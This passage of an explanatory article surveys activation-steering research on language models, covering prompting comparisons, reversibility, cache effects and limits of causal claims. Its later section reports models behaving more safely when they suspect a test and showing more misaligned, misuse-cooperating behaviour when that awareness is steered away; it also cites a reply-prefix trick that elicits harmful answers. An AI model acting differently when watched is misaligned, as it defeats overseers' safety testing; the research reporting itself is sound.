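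They then varied how often they steered, using 512 problems. Steering once, before the first calculation, helped on some problems and hurt on others. Steering before every calculation, or at several points around each one, changed more answers but mainly increased the number that got worse. The largest increases in harm came from steering at several points. In *VERS*, by contrast, repeated steering against doubt kept working. This may be because a push against doubtful phrases can be the same everywhere, whereas the right next step in a puzzle depends on the numbers left.

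The model has only 3 million parameters and was trained only on this puzzle, so a large language model might still have such a direction. But the result does show that a direction can predict success very well without being useful for producing it. Nwadike and colleagues also cite studies that improved accuracy by steering habits such as excessive reflection. Such habits may be easier to steer than correctness itself.

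### Comparing steering with a prompt

Most companies would first try to change an assistant's behaviour with a prompt. In AxBench, the best-known early comparison of prompting and steering (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), prompting worked better than steering at getting a requested concept into the text. *Beyond Multiple Choice*, a study of summarisation in the Findings of EACL 2026, found that combining moderate steering with a prompt worked best.

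A newer comparison supports combining steering with prompting, at least for single answers. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) gave two models occupational roles, such as corporate lawyer. A reply counted as a success if a judge model rated it coherent and fully in role. Steering alone raised the success rate by up to 22.8 percentage points on Qwen2.5-7B and up to 7.0 on Llama-3.1-8B. At best, it matched a role prompt on Qwen and was about 20 points behind one on Llama. Adding a weak steering vector to the role prompt raised the success rate by 5.0 to 7.8 points over the prompt alone in the settings where the text stayed coherent.

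Over 30 turns on Qwen, the combination started stronger than the prompt alone but faded to the same level. Testing only the first answer would therefore have overestimated the benefit of adding the vector. The role faded at about the same rate with the vector alone as with the prompt alone. On Llama, the vector alone was weaker than the prompt throughout.

Better steering vectors may narrow the gap with prompting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that removes the parts of a vector that reflect topic or style rather than the target. On Gemma-2-9B, the method beat a short prompt on truthfulness (92.2 against 71.9), personality traits (82.4 against 70.4) and emotions (89.4 against 76.7). Prompting remained ahead on AxBench's concepts, scoring 1.03 out of 2 against 0.84. Over 20 turns, the method kept a joint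 score of 80 per cent for concept and fluency and ended about level with a system prompt, while other steering methods drifted. The researchers tuned their method separately for each concept, so a more carefully written prompt might have closed some of the gaps where prompting trailed.

### Testing a whole conversation

A steered behaviour can weaken over a conversation even when the vector's effect stays constant. *Model vs. User* (2026) tracked the values that models expressed from turn to turn and found drift even without steering, often from a strong first reply to a milder level. The tester therefore has to compare turn ten with steering to turn ten without it, rather than to turn one.

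The text can also deteriorate gradually over a conversation. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering Llama-3.3-70B kept the activations far along the steering direction at every turn. In a test involving dismissiveness, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4 to 18 per cent by turn nine under this method. Repetition stayed stable under another method, which moved the activations much less.

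The diet company should run the same scripted conversations with no intervention, with its instruction to correct errors, with the vector, and with both. In each script, the user could repeat the false statement at turns two, five and ten, and then ask for a diary entry. The company can label every reply as before, but should also check the diary entry. Fixed scripts make the four conditions comparable, though some later messages won't fit what the assistant has just said. A second model can play the user more naturally, but each condition gets different messages, so the company needs more conversations to detect an effect of the same size.

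### When a prompt is not enough

The case for an internal intervention is strongest when nobody can put the desired change into words. A prompt to "reason better" gives no method, but a vector built from a stronger model's solutions may contain information the smaller model can use. The maths results on Qwen are consistent with this, since steering helped a little and the prompt didn't, but a gain of eight problems out of 280 is weak evidence. Users can also adjust the strength of an intervention more finely than the wording of a prompt.

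The other case is a prompt that the model ignores or that users can override. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models can drift from their system prompts within eight rounds of conversation. A steering vector stays in place even if a user writes "forget your instructions". But the conversation still affects the output, and the steered roles also faded. The company should use the vector for this reason only if it holds up better than the prompt in a test with users who push back.

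Most of these results come from models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion, and the study of repetition used a 70-billion-parameter model. It is uncertain how far these results apply to the largest commercial systems. A model that follows instructions more closely leaves less for a vector to add, but a harmful vector can also lower its score further. Gemma completed only 3 of the 600 longer tool conversations without steering, so even a very harmful vector could hardly have lowered its score, whereas a system that completes most of them could fail hundreds more. Testing this requires access to the system's activations, which customers who use a model only through its public interface usually don't have.

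## Removing and reversing the intervention

"Reversible" can mean that the opposite push has the opposite effect, that behaviour returns to baseline when steering stops, or that someone can undo a lasting change to the model's weights. An intervention can be reversible in one sense but not the others. Suppose the diet company's steered assistant starts contradicting users who are right, and the company wants its old assistant back. It could add the vector instead of subtracting it, or switch the steering off. If it had built the change into the weights, it would have to undo that edit.

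### Whether the opposite push has the opposite effect

Researchers can weaken a behaviour by subtracting a direction or by ablating it. Ablation removes the activations' entire component along the direction, so it tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. Adding the direction can't test that, because it may cause a behaviour that the model normally produces in some other way.

Wang and colleagues compared adding directions with ablating them for two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Models refuse harmful requests because of safety training, but they also refuse harmless ones if instructed to refuse everything. For the safety refusals, one direction was enough both to cause refusals and to stop them, and extra directions hardly helped. For the instructed refusals, even five directions did not give reliable control. In Llama, adding directions had nearly its full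 effect with three, but ablation didn't stop the refusals. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also made the text incoherent. The comparison slightly favours adding, because the researchers tuned its layer and strength but ablated over a fixed range of layers. Even so, removing a vector that produces refusals does not necessarily stop them.

Even when steering works in both directions, the usable range of strengths may differ between them. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards and away from six traits, including malice, sycophancy and humour. Strong steering damaged coherence in both directions, but the damage began earlier and grew faster when they amplified a trait. Their explanation is that suppressing a trait moves the text towards the neutral replies a model usually writes, while amplifying it moves the text away from them.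 For every trait except hallucination, scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by no more than 0.5 per cent, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. The researchers traced the traits mainly to three attention heads in each model, and steering only those heads did less damage to coherence.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) found that adding and subtracting a cooperation direction in Llama-3-8B had very uneven effects in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. At strength −5, the probability of the word "Cooperate" against "Defect" fell from 39.3 to 0.5 per cent, but at +5 it rose only to 50.9. The starting point doesn't explain the difference, since the fall is still about ten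 times the rise in log-odds. Cooperation reached 97.4 per cent at +15, but the text was already visibly worse at +10, a decline that the two-word probability doesn't measure.

Part of this unevenness came from the method. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also set the component along the direction to a fixed value, at one token in one layer. As they raised that value, cooperation rose steadily from 0 to 92.5 per cent, and the text stayed fluent. But this smooth two-way control depends on one particular vector. When they rebuilt the direction from new samples, it was almost at right angles to the original, and setting its component never raised cooperation above 51 per cent.

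A steering vector can have the opposite of its intended effect. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, stored users' preferences as vectors and added them in later conversations. A vector built by subtracting "I'm a huge jazz fan" from "I can't stand jazz music" moved recommendations away from jazz. When Jumle instead subtracted the average of similar sentences about other kinds of music, the vector moved recommendations towards jazz. The other dislikes he tested gave the same result. He attributes this to the vector mostly encoding the topic, because models represent negation only weakly.

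In the diet company's sweep, adding and subtracting the vector at strength 0.1 had roughly opposite effects. But adding the vector doesn't undo earlier steering. Adding it while still subtracting it at the same layer and tokens cancels the subtraction exactly, which is the same as switching the steering off. Adding it in later turns pushes the assistant towards agreement while the earlier replies stay in the conversation.

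### What remains when the steering stops

Once steering is removed, the model normally returns to its baseline behavior in a new conversation, because the weights haven't changed and the input contains nothing written under steering. The company can check this by running the same messages with the same random seeds and comparing the replies with the baseline replies token by token.

Starting a new conversation doesn't guarantee a return to baseline if the system stores vectors between conversations. Jumle's memory reapplies a stored vector whenever a new conversation resembles the one in which it was created. In his tests, about 98 per cent of replies to unrelated prompts were identical to replies without the memory, compared with only 6 to 10 per cent when he forced the memory to stay on. The matching step therefore worked well.

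In an ongoing conversation, the steered text remains, and so does the key-value (KV) cache. For each token, every attention layer stores a key and a value. A later token compares its own query vector, q, with the stored keys, K, to decide how much weight each earlier token gets, and then takes a weighted average of the stored values, V:

$$\text{attention}(q)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

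where d is the length of a key. When the company steers at layer 14, the layers after it compute their keys and values from altered activations. Those stay in the cache after the steering stops, and later replies draw on them.

Editing the cache once is enough to change a whole answer. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) tried to make small models reason step by step. They averaged the differences in last-token keys and values between prompts whose examples included worked reasoning and prompts whose examples gave only the answers. After a model had processed a new prompt, they added these averages to the cache at one token position in every layer, then let the model write its answer without further edits. Llama-3.2-3B's score rose from 74.3 to 79.3 per cent on ARC-Challenge but fell from 68.5 to 67.2 per cent on school maths problems.

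This doesn't prove that the cache alone carries the effect to the end of an answer. The edit might change only the opening words, and the rest could follow from those. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that for many behaviours, steering only the start of a reply can replace steering all of it. However, its experiments don't separate the effect of the text from that of the model's internal state.

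*Latent Introspection* (2026) separated the effect of the cache from the effect of the text. The researchers kept the first reply fixed and steered the model only while it processed that reply into the cache. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text contained no clue, so any detection had to come from the cache. In *MEMENTO* (2026), models summarised blocks of their own reasoning and continued from the summaries. The researchers kept the summaries word for word but recomputed their cache without the original reasoning. Performance fell by 15 points, which shows that a cache can carry information that its text doesn't.

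Clearing only part of the cache may not be enough. In one test in *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), a model could cancel an order only if its status was "pending". The researchers changed the status to "shipped" and recomputed the cache for that field alone, which did almost nothing to correct the model's decision. Recomputing the field and everything after it corrected the decision fully. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) likewise found that some models could still recover a secret code after the code's own cache entries were gone. To remove the traces of steering from the cache, the company would have to recompute it from the first steered token onwards, and the steered replies would still be in the conversation.

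### An off–on–off test

The company can measure how much of steering's effect remains after it stops by switching steering on and off within one conversation. It uses a script of nine messages, each containing a false statement, and keeps steering off for turns 1 to 3, on for turns 4 to 6 and off again for turns 7 to 9. Because the model's answers may drift over a conversation even without steering, the company should compare the last three turns with the same turns of an unsteered conversation.

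To find the cause of any remaining effect, the company can combine steered and unsteered text with steered and unsteered caches. These results are invented:

| Replies in turns 4–6 | Cache for those turns | Endorsement in turns 7–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Unsteered | 30% |
| Unsteered | Computed with steering | 28% |
| Steered | Recomputed without steering | 22% |
| Steered | Computed with steering | 19% |

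After the company switches the steering off, endorsement stays at 19 per cent instead of returning to 30. Recomputing the cache recovers only 3 of the missing 11 points. The text of the conversation accounts for the other 8, perhaps because the assistant has just corrected the user three times and keeps doing so. If steering had caused a harmful habit, such as contradicting users who are right, that habit could persist too.

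The test needs several measurements:

- the share of replies with each of the four labels at every turn, with true and false statements counted separately;
- the size of the effect in turns 4 to 6, since a return to baseline is uninformative if the steering did nothing;
- the number of turns before the difference from the unsteered conversation falls within a margin set in advance;
- the same measurements with a matched random vector in turns 4 to 6, in case any disturbance leaves a similar trace.

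Ordinary sampling makes small leftover effects hard to detect. If the endorsement rate is about 30 per cent and conversations are independent, estimating the difference between two conditions at one turn to within 3 points takes about 1,800 conversations per condition. The company can measure the cache's effect more precisely by running the same text with both caches and comparing the next-token probabilities. *VERS* used a similar method on 789 finished answers, running each with and without steering at the paragraph breaks, so any change at the other tokens could come only through the cache.

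The timing of the steered turns may also matter. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), steering had less effect the later in an answer it began. The company should therefore also vary when in the conversation the steering starts.

No published study appears to have run the full off–on–off test within one conversation. The closest study, *Latent Introspection*, measures whether a model detects the earlier steering, not whether its behaviour returns to normal.

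### Undoing a change to the weights

Ablation can also become a permanent edit. The researcher removes the direction d from every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

$$W'=W-a\,dd^{\top}W$$

where a is 1 for full removal and smaller for partial removal. Someone who knows d and a can reverse a partial edit, because the edited matrix still contains a share 1 − a of the original component. With a at 0.5, doubling what remains restores it. After full removal nothing remains to scale up, so the company would need a copy of the original weights or of the part it removed.

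Further training can bring the behaviour back without undoing the edit. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters so that they refused less, and separately so that they gave shorter answers. They then trained the edited models either on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or on scores from a reward model (RLHF). These are the averages:

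| | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

About 0.1 per cent of the supervised training examples were refusals, yet refusal rates after supervised training ranged from 45 to 86 per cent. Supervised training and RLHF used different data and settings, so the table doesn't show that RLHF is generally safer for such edits.

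Training returned SOLAR-10.7B's refusal rate to about its original level but did not fully reverse the edit. The rate fell from 0.60 to 0.04 after the edit and rose to 0.62 after training. When Glass and colleagues gave the unedited model the same training, its refusal rate rose to 0.79, so the edited model still refused less than it would have without the edit.

Almost none of the recovery came from reversing the edit. Glass and colleagues treated the edit E and the later training update U as long lists of numbers and computed how much of E the update cancelled:

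$$\text{reversal}=-\frac{\langle U,E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^2}$$

For example, if the edit is (−2, 0) and the update is (0.01, 1.5), the update is large but cancels only 0.5 per cent of the edit. Across all 20 training runs, the update cancelled at most 0.79 per cent of the edit. The models had apparently regained the behaviour through another mechanism, which the researchers didn't identify. They suspect that steering along the original direction again would no longer stop the refusals, but didn't test this.

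Inspecting the weights can therefore confirm that the edit is present but not that it still works. Reversing the edit after further training may not restore the old behaviour, because the changes from that training would remain. If the diet company fine-tunes its assistant, it can rebuild its vector, which isn't part of the weights, and repeat its tests.

### When the model returns to the topic by itself

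A model sometimes partly reverses the effect of steering in its output while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary tasks while steering them towards an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every token. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they turned up a feature for body positions. The model began to discuss standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still included a reference to Snell's law in optics, so the steering was still having an effect.

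Llama-3.3-70B restarted explicitly in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered trials, and the new attempt was better in 3.8 per cent. The other four models, all smaller, stayed below 1 per cent. These rates depend on the setup. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted each feature's strength so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100, and they chose a layer where the effect was easier to see. The judge didn't count cases where the model returned to the topic without explicitly restarting.

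In the control without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Steering with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a restart rate of 3.6 per cent, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

In another control, McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of the steered replies to an unsteered copy of the model, with a fresh cache. This copy restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the matched steered model. About 95 per cent of the copy's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes a good recovery less likely. In the off–on–off test, steered text can likewise prompt a correction after the steering stops.

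Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain. In 447 recoveries, the text after the restart scored 54.5 for relevance on a separate scale. Steered text that followed an on-topic passage of similar length scored 30.4, and steered text with no such passage scored 8.7. On-topic context explains about half the improvement. The rest could come from an internal mechanism or from the particular wording of the correction. The comparison may favour the natural recoveries, since the researchers selected cases in which the second attempt had improved.

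McKenzie and colleagues looked for an internal cause by comparing the model's answers paired with the right questions and with the wrong ones, and found 26 features whose activity differed. Setting these features to zero during steering cut the restart rate by 25 per cent, from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, and successful recoveries fell from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Removing random features of similar activity raised successful recoveries to 4.2 per cent, a change within the margin of error. On 20 new questions, removing the 26 features cut recoveries by between 30 and 45 per cent. The features evidently contribute to restarts, but most restarts happened without them. About half of them were more active on on-topic text, so as a group they do not simply detect off-topic text.

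Such recoveries could help against an attacker who steers a model away from its task, but they could also weaken steering that a company wants, since the model cannot distinguish the two. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent, so a similar line in a system prompt might interfere with a useful steering vector. Without that instruction, recovery is too rare to serve as a defence by itself, and nobody knows whether it occurs when the steering concerns honesty or harmful content.

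The diet company's vector keeps the assistant on the subject of food, so it may not trigger restarts. The company can find out by counting phrases such as "wait" and "actually" with and without steering, and by having its judge read every reply to the end. The judge needs the whole reply because the assistant can start correctly and then give the wrong advice, as in "The sugar does count. Actually, you're right, drink as much as you like."

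## What one successful intervention does not show

Suppose the diet company's vector brings endorsement down to 5 per cent, as claimed. That drop alone would not show that the assistant represents agreeableness along this direction, that the vector acts on the process that normally produces agreement, that a good enough prompt could put the assistant in the same internal state, or that the vector will work in next year's model.

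### Different vectors with the same output

Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, h₁ and h₂, and its score for correcting the user is h₁ + 2h₂. Adding any one of the vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) or (−2, 2) raises the score by 2, even though the second is at 90° to the first and the third is at 135° to it. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which vector was added, let alone which one stands for "correcting the user".

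Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this example. For a small push, steering changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where J is the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each number in the activation. If some direction v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv$$

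and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. In the toy model, v₀ is (2, −1) or any multiple of it. Infinitely many vectors then fit the same results, which makes the steering vector non-identifiable.

The proof assumes that the model is smooth, that the prompts bring out different degrees of the trait, and that steering can affect the output. It also needs a direction v₀ that has no effect on the output. Such a direction may not exist, because a model has far more output scores than an activation has numbers. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions have almost no effect in practice, but these would still change the outputs slightly. The proof also treats J as fixed, but J changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ must have no effect on the output for any of the prompts.

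The experiments covered five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular direction to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Vectors from two different methods also had similar effects, although the cosine similarities between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. But in a further test, the difference for two traits reached about 0.7 on ordinary prompts, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

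The scores for the next token give less support. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved these scores 54 to 105 per cent as far as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved them further, but replacement also changes the activation about 1.41 times as much as adding a perpendicular vector of the same length. Even if no direction were special, the shift from adding a perpendicular vector would therefore be expected to be about 0.71 times the shift from replacement. The ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama. Llama's lower ratios are some evidence that perpendicular directions matter less in that model. The experiments therefore show that different vectors can produce the same trait score, but not that they leave the model's output the same.

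More measurements narrow the choice of vector. Suppose the toy model's score for disputing true statements is h₁ − h₂. Adding (2, 0) raises it by 2, (0, 1) lowers it by 1 and (−2, 2) lowers it by 4, so the three vectors are no longer equivalent. Two independent scores are enough to determine two numbers, but a real activation has thousands. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest adding assumptions about structure, such as sparsity, though they haven't tested whether these would identify a single vector.

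### Whether the model normally works that way

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether a model uses an edited value. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activations at the token where the model had just written it, and left the written text unchanged.

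Suppose a model doing sums has reached 7, and someone changes its internal total to 9. A model that uses this total will write 12 if the next step is "add 3" and 18 if it is "double it". An edit that only pushed the model towards writing 12 would produce 12 in both cases, so trying only "add 3" would not distinguish the two kinds of edit.

The model used the edited value, applying the next move to the edited state in 80 per cent of cases under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another, compared with about 2 per cent for edits in random subspaces of the same dimension. When Shih and colleagues changed the next move, the answer changed to match. They also copied in an activation from another sequence where the next bit was different, and the model still followed the current move in 80 per cent of cases under the first set of rules. Mistral-7B gave similar results. They call the edited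 part of the activation a register.

They then tried a function vector, which is the average output of the attention heads that contribute most to a task. It produced the target result on 64.3 per cent of held-out examples under the first set of rules, compared with 80 per cent for the direct edit. The two interventions changed the model's internal state differently, though their outputs alone might suggest that they do the same thing. The function vector's update was 2.19 times the size of the direct edit, the median cosine between them was 0.254, and only 5.7 to 13.4 per cent of the function vector update's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace that contains the register.

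That share is small, but a random vector would have only about 0.4 per cent of its squared length there, so the function vector is somewhat related to the register. Later layers might also convert the rest of the update into a change to the register, or the model might store the state in a second place. The 64.3 per cent is less impressive if the target was only the hidden bit, since guessing between two values would be right half the time.

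For ordinary word tasks, the researchers used prompts whose worked examples had been shuffled, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish for "cat". The same prompts with the right pairs supplied the target activations. The reference effect comes from replacing the last token's activation with the target activation at the chosen layer and every later one. Qwen turned verbs from present to past tense, and Llama translated English into Spanish:

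| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Target activation at the chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Target activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural size they had almost no effect, and inserting the model's own target activation at one layer had almost none either. So the successful vectors did not work by recreating the activation the model normally has at that point.

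Shih and colleagues also compared each function vector with four other directions of the same length. In Llama, these had effects between −0.316 and 0.085, so the function vector's success depended on its direction. In Qwen, a random direction reached 0.175, but the other three reached 0.612 to 0.665, more than the function vector itself. Two of those three were the natural difference between the correct and shuffled prompts, greatly enlarged, so their success is not surprising. The third was a function vector for a different task. Its effect is better evidence that Qwen's response wasn't specific, which a test using only the random direction would have missed.

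The researchers ran two further tests on both models. In the first, they subtracted the vector a few layers after adding it, which removed its task-specific effect. This suggests that the models had not turned the added vector into a lasting task state within those layers. In the second, they swapped the answer labels. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect remained tied to the old ones.

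The main comparison covers only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. A model could also build up the task state over several layers or hold it at several tokens. Replacing one activation would then fail even if that activation were part of the normal mechanism.

### Whether a prompt could produce the same state

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost no steered activation exactly matches one that a prompt produces. A prompt is a finite string of tokens, so all prompts can be numbered one by one, and each gives one activation at a given token and layer. Prompts therefore produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space. If activations were single numbers and prompts could produce only 0.12, 0.47 and 0.81, adding 0.20 to the first would give 0.32, which no prompt produces. Adding an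 amount chosen at random from a continuous range would give 0.47 or 0.81 with probability zero.

Researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors aren't random. A vector built from one pair of prompts can make a steered activation match a natural one exactly, since adding the difference between two activations to one of them gives the other. The theorem therefore requires at least two prompts on each side. For a given pair of prompts, the distance between the steered and the natural activation is an analytic function of the model's weights (a strong form of smoothness). Such a function is zero either for all weights or for a negligible set of them. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, so it can be zero only for a negligible set. They also show that if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations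 almost surely differ again at the next.

The result concerns only exact matches, so it is weaker than it may sound. Even a push too small to change a single word of the output would almost surely produce an activation that no prompt produces exactly. A prompt could still come very close to the steered state, or lead to the same behaviour from a different state. The proof also doesn't cover the rounding that computers do.

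The researchers tested how closely prompts can reproduce steered activations. For three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, they tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, looking for one that reproduced the recorded activation. This search recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations, but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. The closest tokens mostly spelled out the original prompt, which produced ordinary unsteered replies.

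That search covers only prompts of the original length, so the researchers also put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, the model began to comply, as it had under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. This is evidence that the two methods work differently inside the model, though some untried prompt might produce activations closer to the steered ones.

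Similar behaviour was easy to get without steering. When its replies were forced to begin with "Here", Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.1 per cent of harmful requests, up from 39.7 per cent. Steering raised the share to 100 per cent. On a version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training, the "Here" trick did not work at all, but steering worked 91 per cent of the time. Steering a model into harmful answers therefore does not show whether a user could get them by typing, so a developer who wants to know has to test prompts as well.

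### A handle on behaviour and an internal variable

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability research often draws stronger causal conclusions than its evidence allows. They distinguish three kinds of claim. For refusal, for example, an association claim is that an activation predicts whether the model refuses. An intervention claim is that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if the activation had been different.

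A successful steering test supports the claim that changing the model's activations along a direction changes its behaviour. The statement that the model "represents honesty" along that direction is a claim about an internal causal variable, a quantity that the model itself computes and then uses. The test doesn't establish this, because a direction that changes behaviour may mix several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or exploit a shortcut that plays no part in the model's normal processing. Shih and colleagues' register has much better support as a causal variable, because later steps used the edited value according to the rules of the task.

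Joshi and colleagues say the stronger claim would have more support if the effect carried over to other kinds of input, if it stayed within a small subspace, and if the intervention combined with the model's other computations as the proposed variable should. The diet company could test the last point by changing what the assistant supposedly believes about how certain the user is, then checking whether its reply, follow-up question and diary entry all change to match.

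Even an intervention that gives control in one setting may not do so in another. The function vectors were specific in Llama but not in Qwen, though the tasks also differed. Cao and colleagues' vector needed different strengths at different layers, and effects vary across inputs within a single model. The company would need to test its vector again after moving it to another layer or model.

### Steering against awareness of being tested

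AI developers use this kind of steering in safety tests. A model may behave better when it represents its situation as a test than it would with real users, so researchers steer against that representation and test again. They report the results in system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests, such as Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 with sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations and with vectors built from contrasting sentences, such as statements that a scenario was fictional or real. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the steered model less often mentioned being tested, and that its rate of misaligned responses sometimes rose. Mishra and colleagues cite a rate of unsafe responses near zero in the standard tests and 8 per cent in one trial with one vector. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* calls the 8 per cent figure "more realistic".

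A vector that made a model less suspicious of being tested could have weakened its ability to recognise harm too, and the result for one vector is weak evidence about others. Large steering changes can also cause unsafe answers by themselves. *The Rogue Scalpel* found this with random directions in other models. Even if neither problem applied, the steered model may not be in a state like that of a model talking to a real user.

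Anthropic examined evaluation awareness again for Claude Opus 4.6. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing it with steering led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. This may mean that the model would assist with misuse more often in real use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Steering also reduced the model's written mentions of being tested more than its unstated awareness, so it may still have suspected a test.

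Control vectors help to separate these explanations. The UK AI Security Institute repeated the Opus 4.6 method on GLM-5, an open-weight model. According to gentic.news, the design used the same contrasting pairs and many control vectors. Even if the test-awareness vectors raised misbehaviour far more than control vectors that disturbed the model equally, the tester would still have to find out whether the test-awareness vectors had removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested or its ability to recognise misuse.

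The newest card covers Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A judge model scored transcripts of automated behaviour audits using readouts of the model's internal states. It found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of that awareness's effect on behaviour. The objection is fair, because a choice shaped by awareness could be safer, less safe or just different. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges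 the model's frequent suspicion of tests makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The steering results for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 show that a good score on a safety test can get worse when someone changes the model's internal state, so the score alone can't establish that the model is safe. But we can't use these results to calculate a corrected score. Estimating how often a model misbehaves in real use requires evidence from real use, or from tests that the model has no reason to suspect.

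### Control without understanding

An engineer could reply that none of this matters to the diet company. Someone with a thermometer and a valve can keep a boiler at 60 degrees without a theory of combustion. Similarly, the company has control if the vector brings endorsement to the predicted rate, stays within its limits, can be switched off and works across the stated messages. This is true even if a thousand other vectors would have worked as well, or if the assistant never enters the steered state by itself.

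This is right for the claim the company made. Joshi and colleagues accept that success on well-chosen practical tasks is a useful guide, but they object that it justifies wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test and fail elsewhere. Suppose the vector works by making the assistant react to the word "since", which introduces many of the false statements in the logs. The company's tests would go well until users began to phrase their mistakes differently. The company could predict that failure if it knew the mechanism, but otherwise it has to keep testing as its users change.

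How much has to be known also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right subspace, while editing one piece of knowledge needs the individual element that stores it. The same vector can therefore be good enough for some claims and not for others:

| Claim | Does it depend on the mechanism? |
|---|---|
| "At strength 0.2, the assistant endorses 5 per cent of errors in messages like these." | No. The company can measure it directly. |
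| "The vector will work in our next model." | Not if the company repeats its tests on that model. Without new tests, it needs a reason to expect the same mechanism there. |
| "The assistant no longer has a tendency to please users." | Yes. The tendency could remain and show itself in ways the readout misses. |
| "If we change this stored fact, every conclusion based on it will change too." | Yes, unless the company tests each conclusion. Later steps must use the edited value. |
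| "With its suspicion removed, the model behaves as it would with real users." | Yes, unless data from real use confirm it. The vector must remove the suspicion and leave the rest of the model's judgement intact. |
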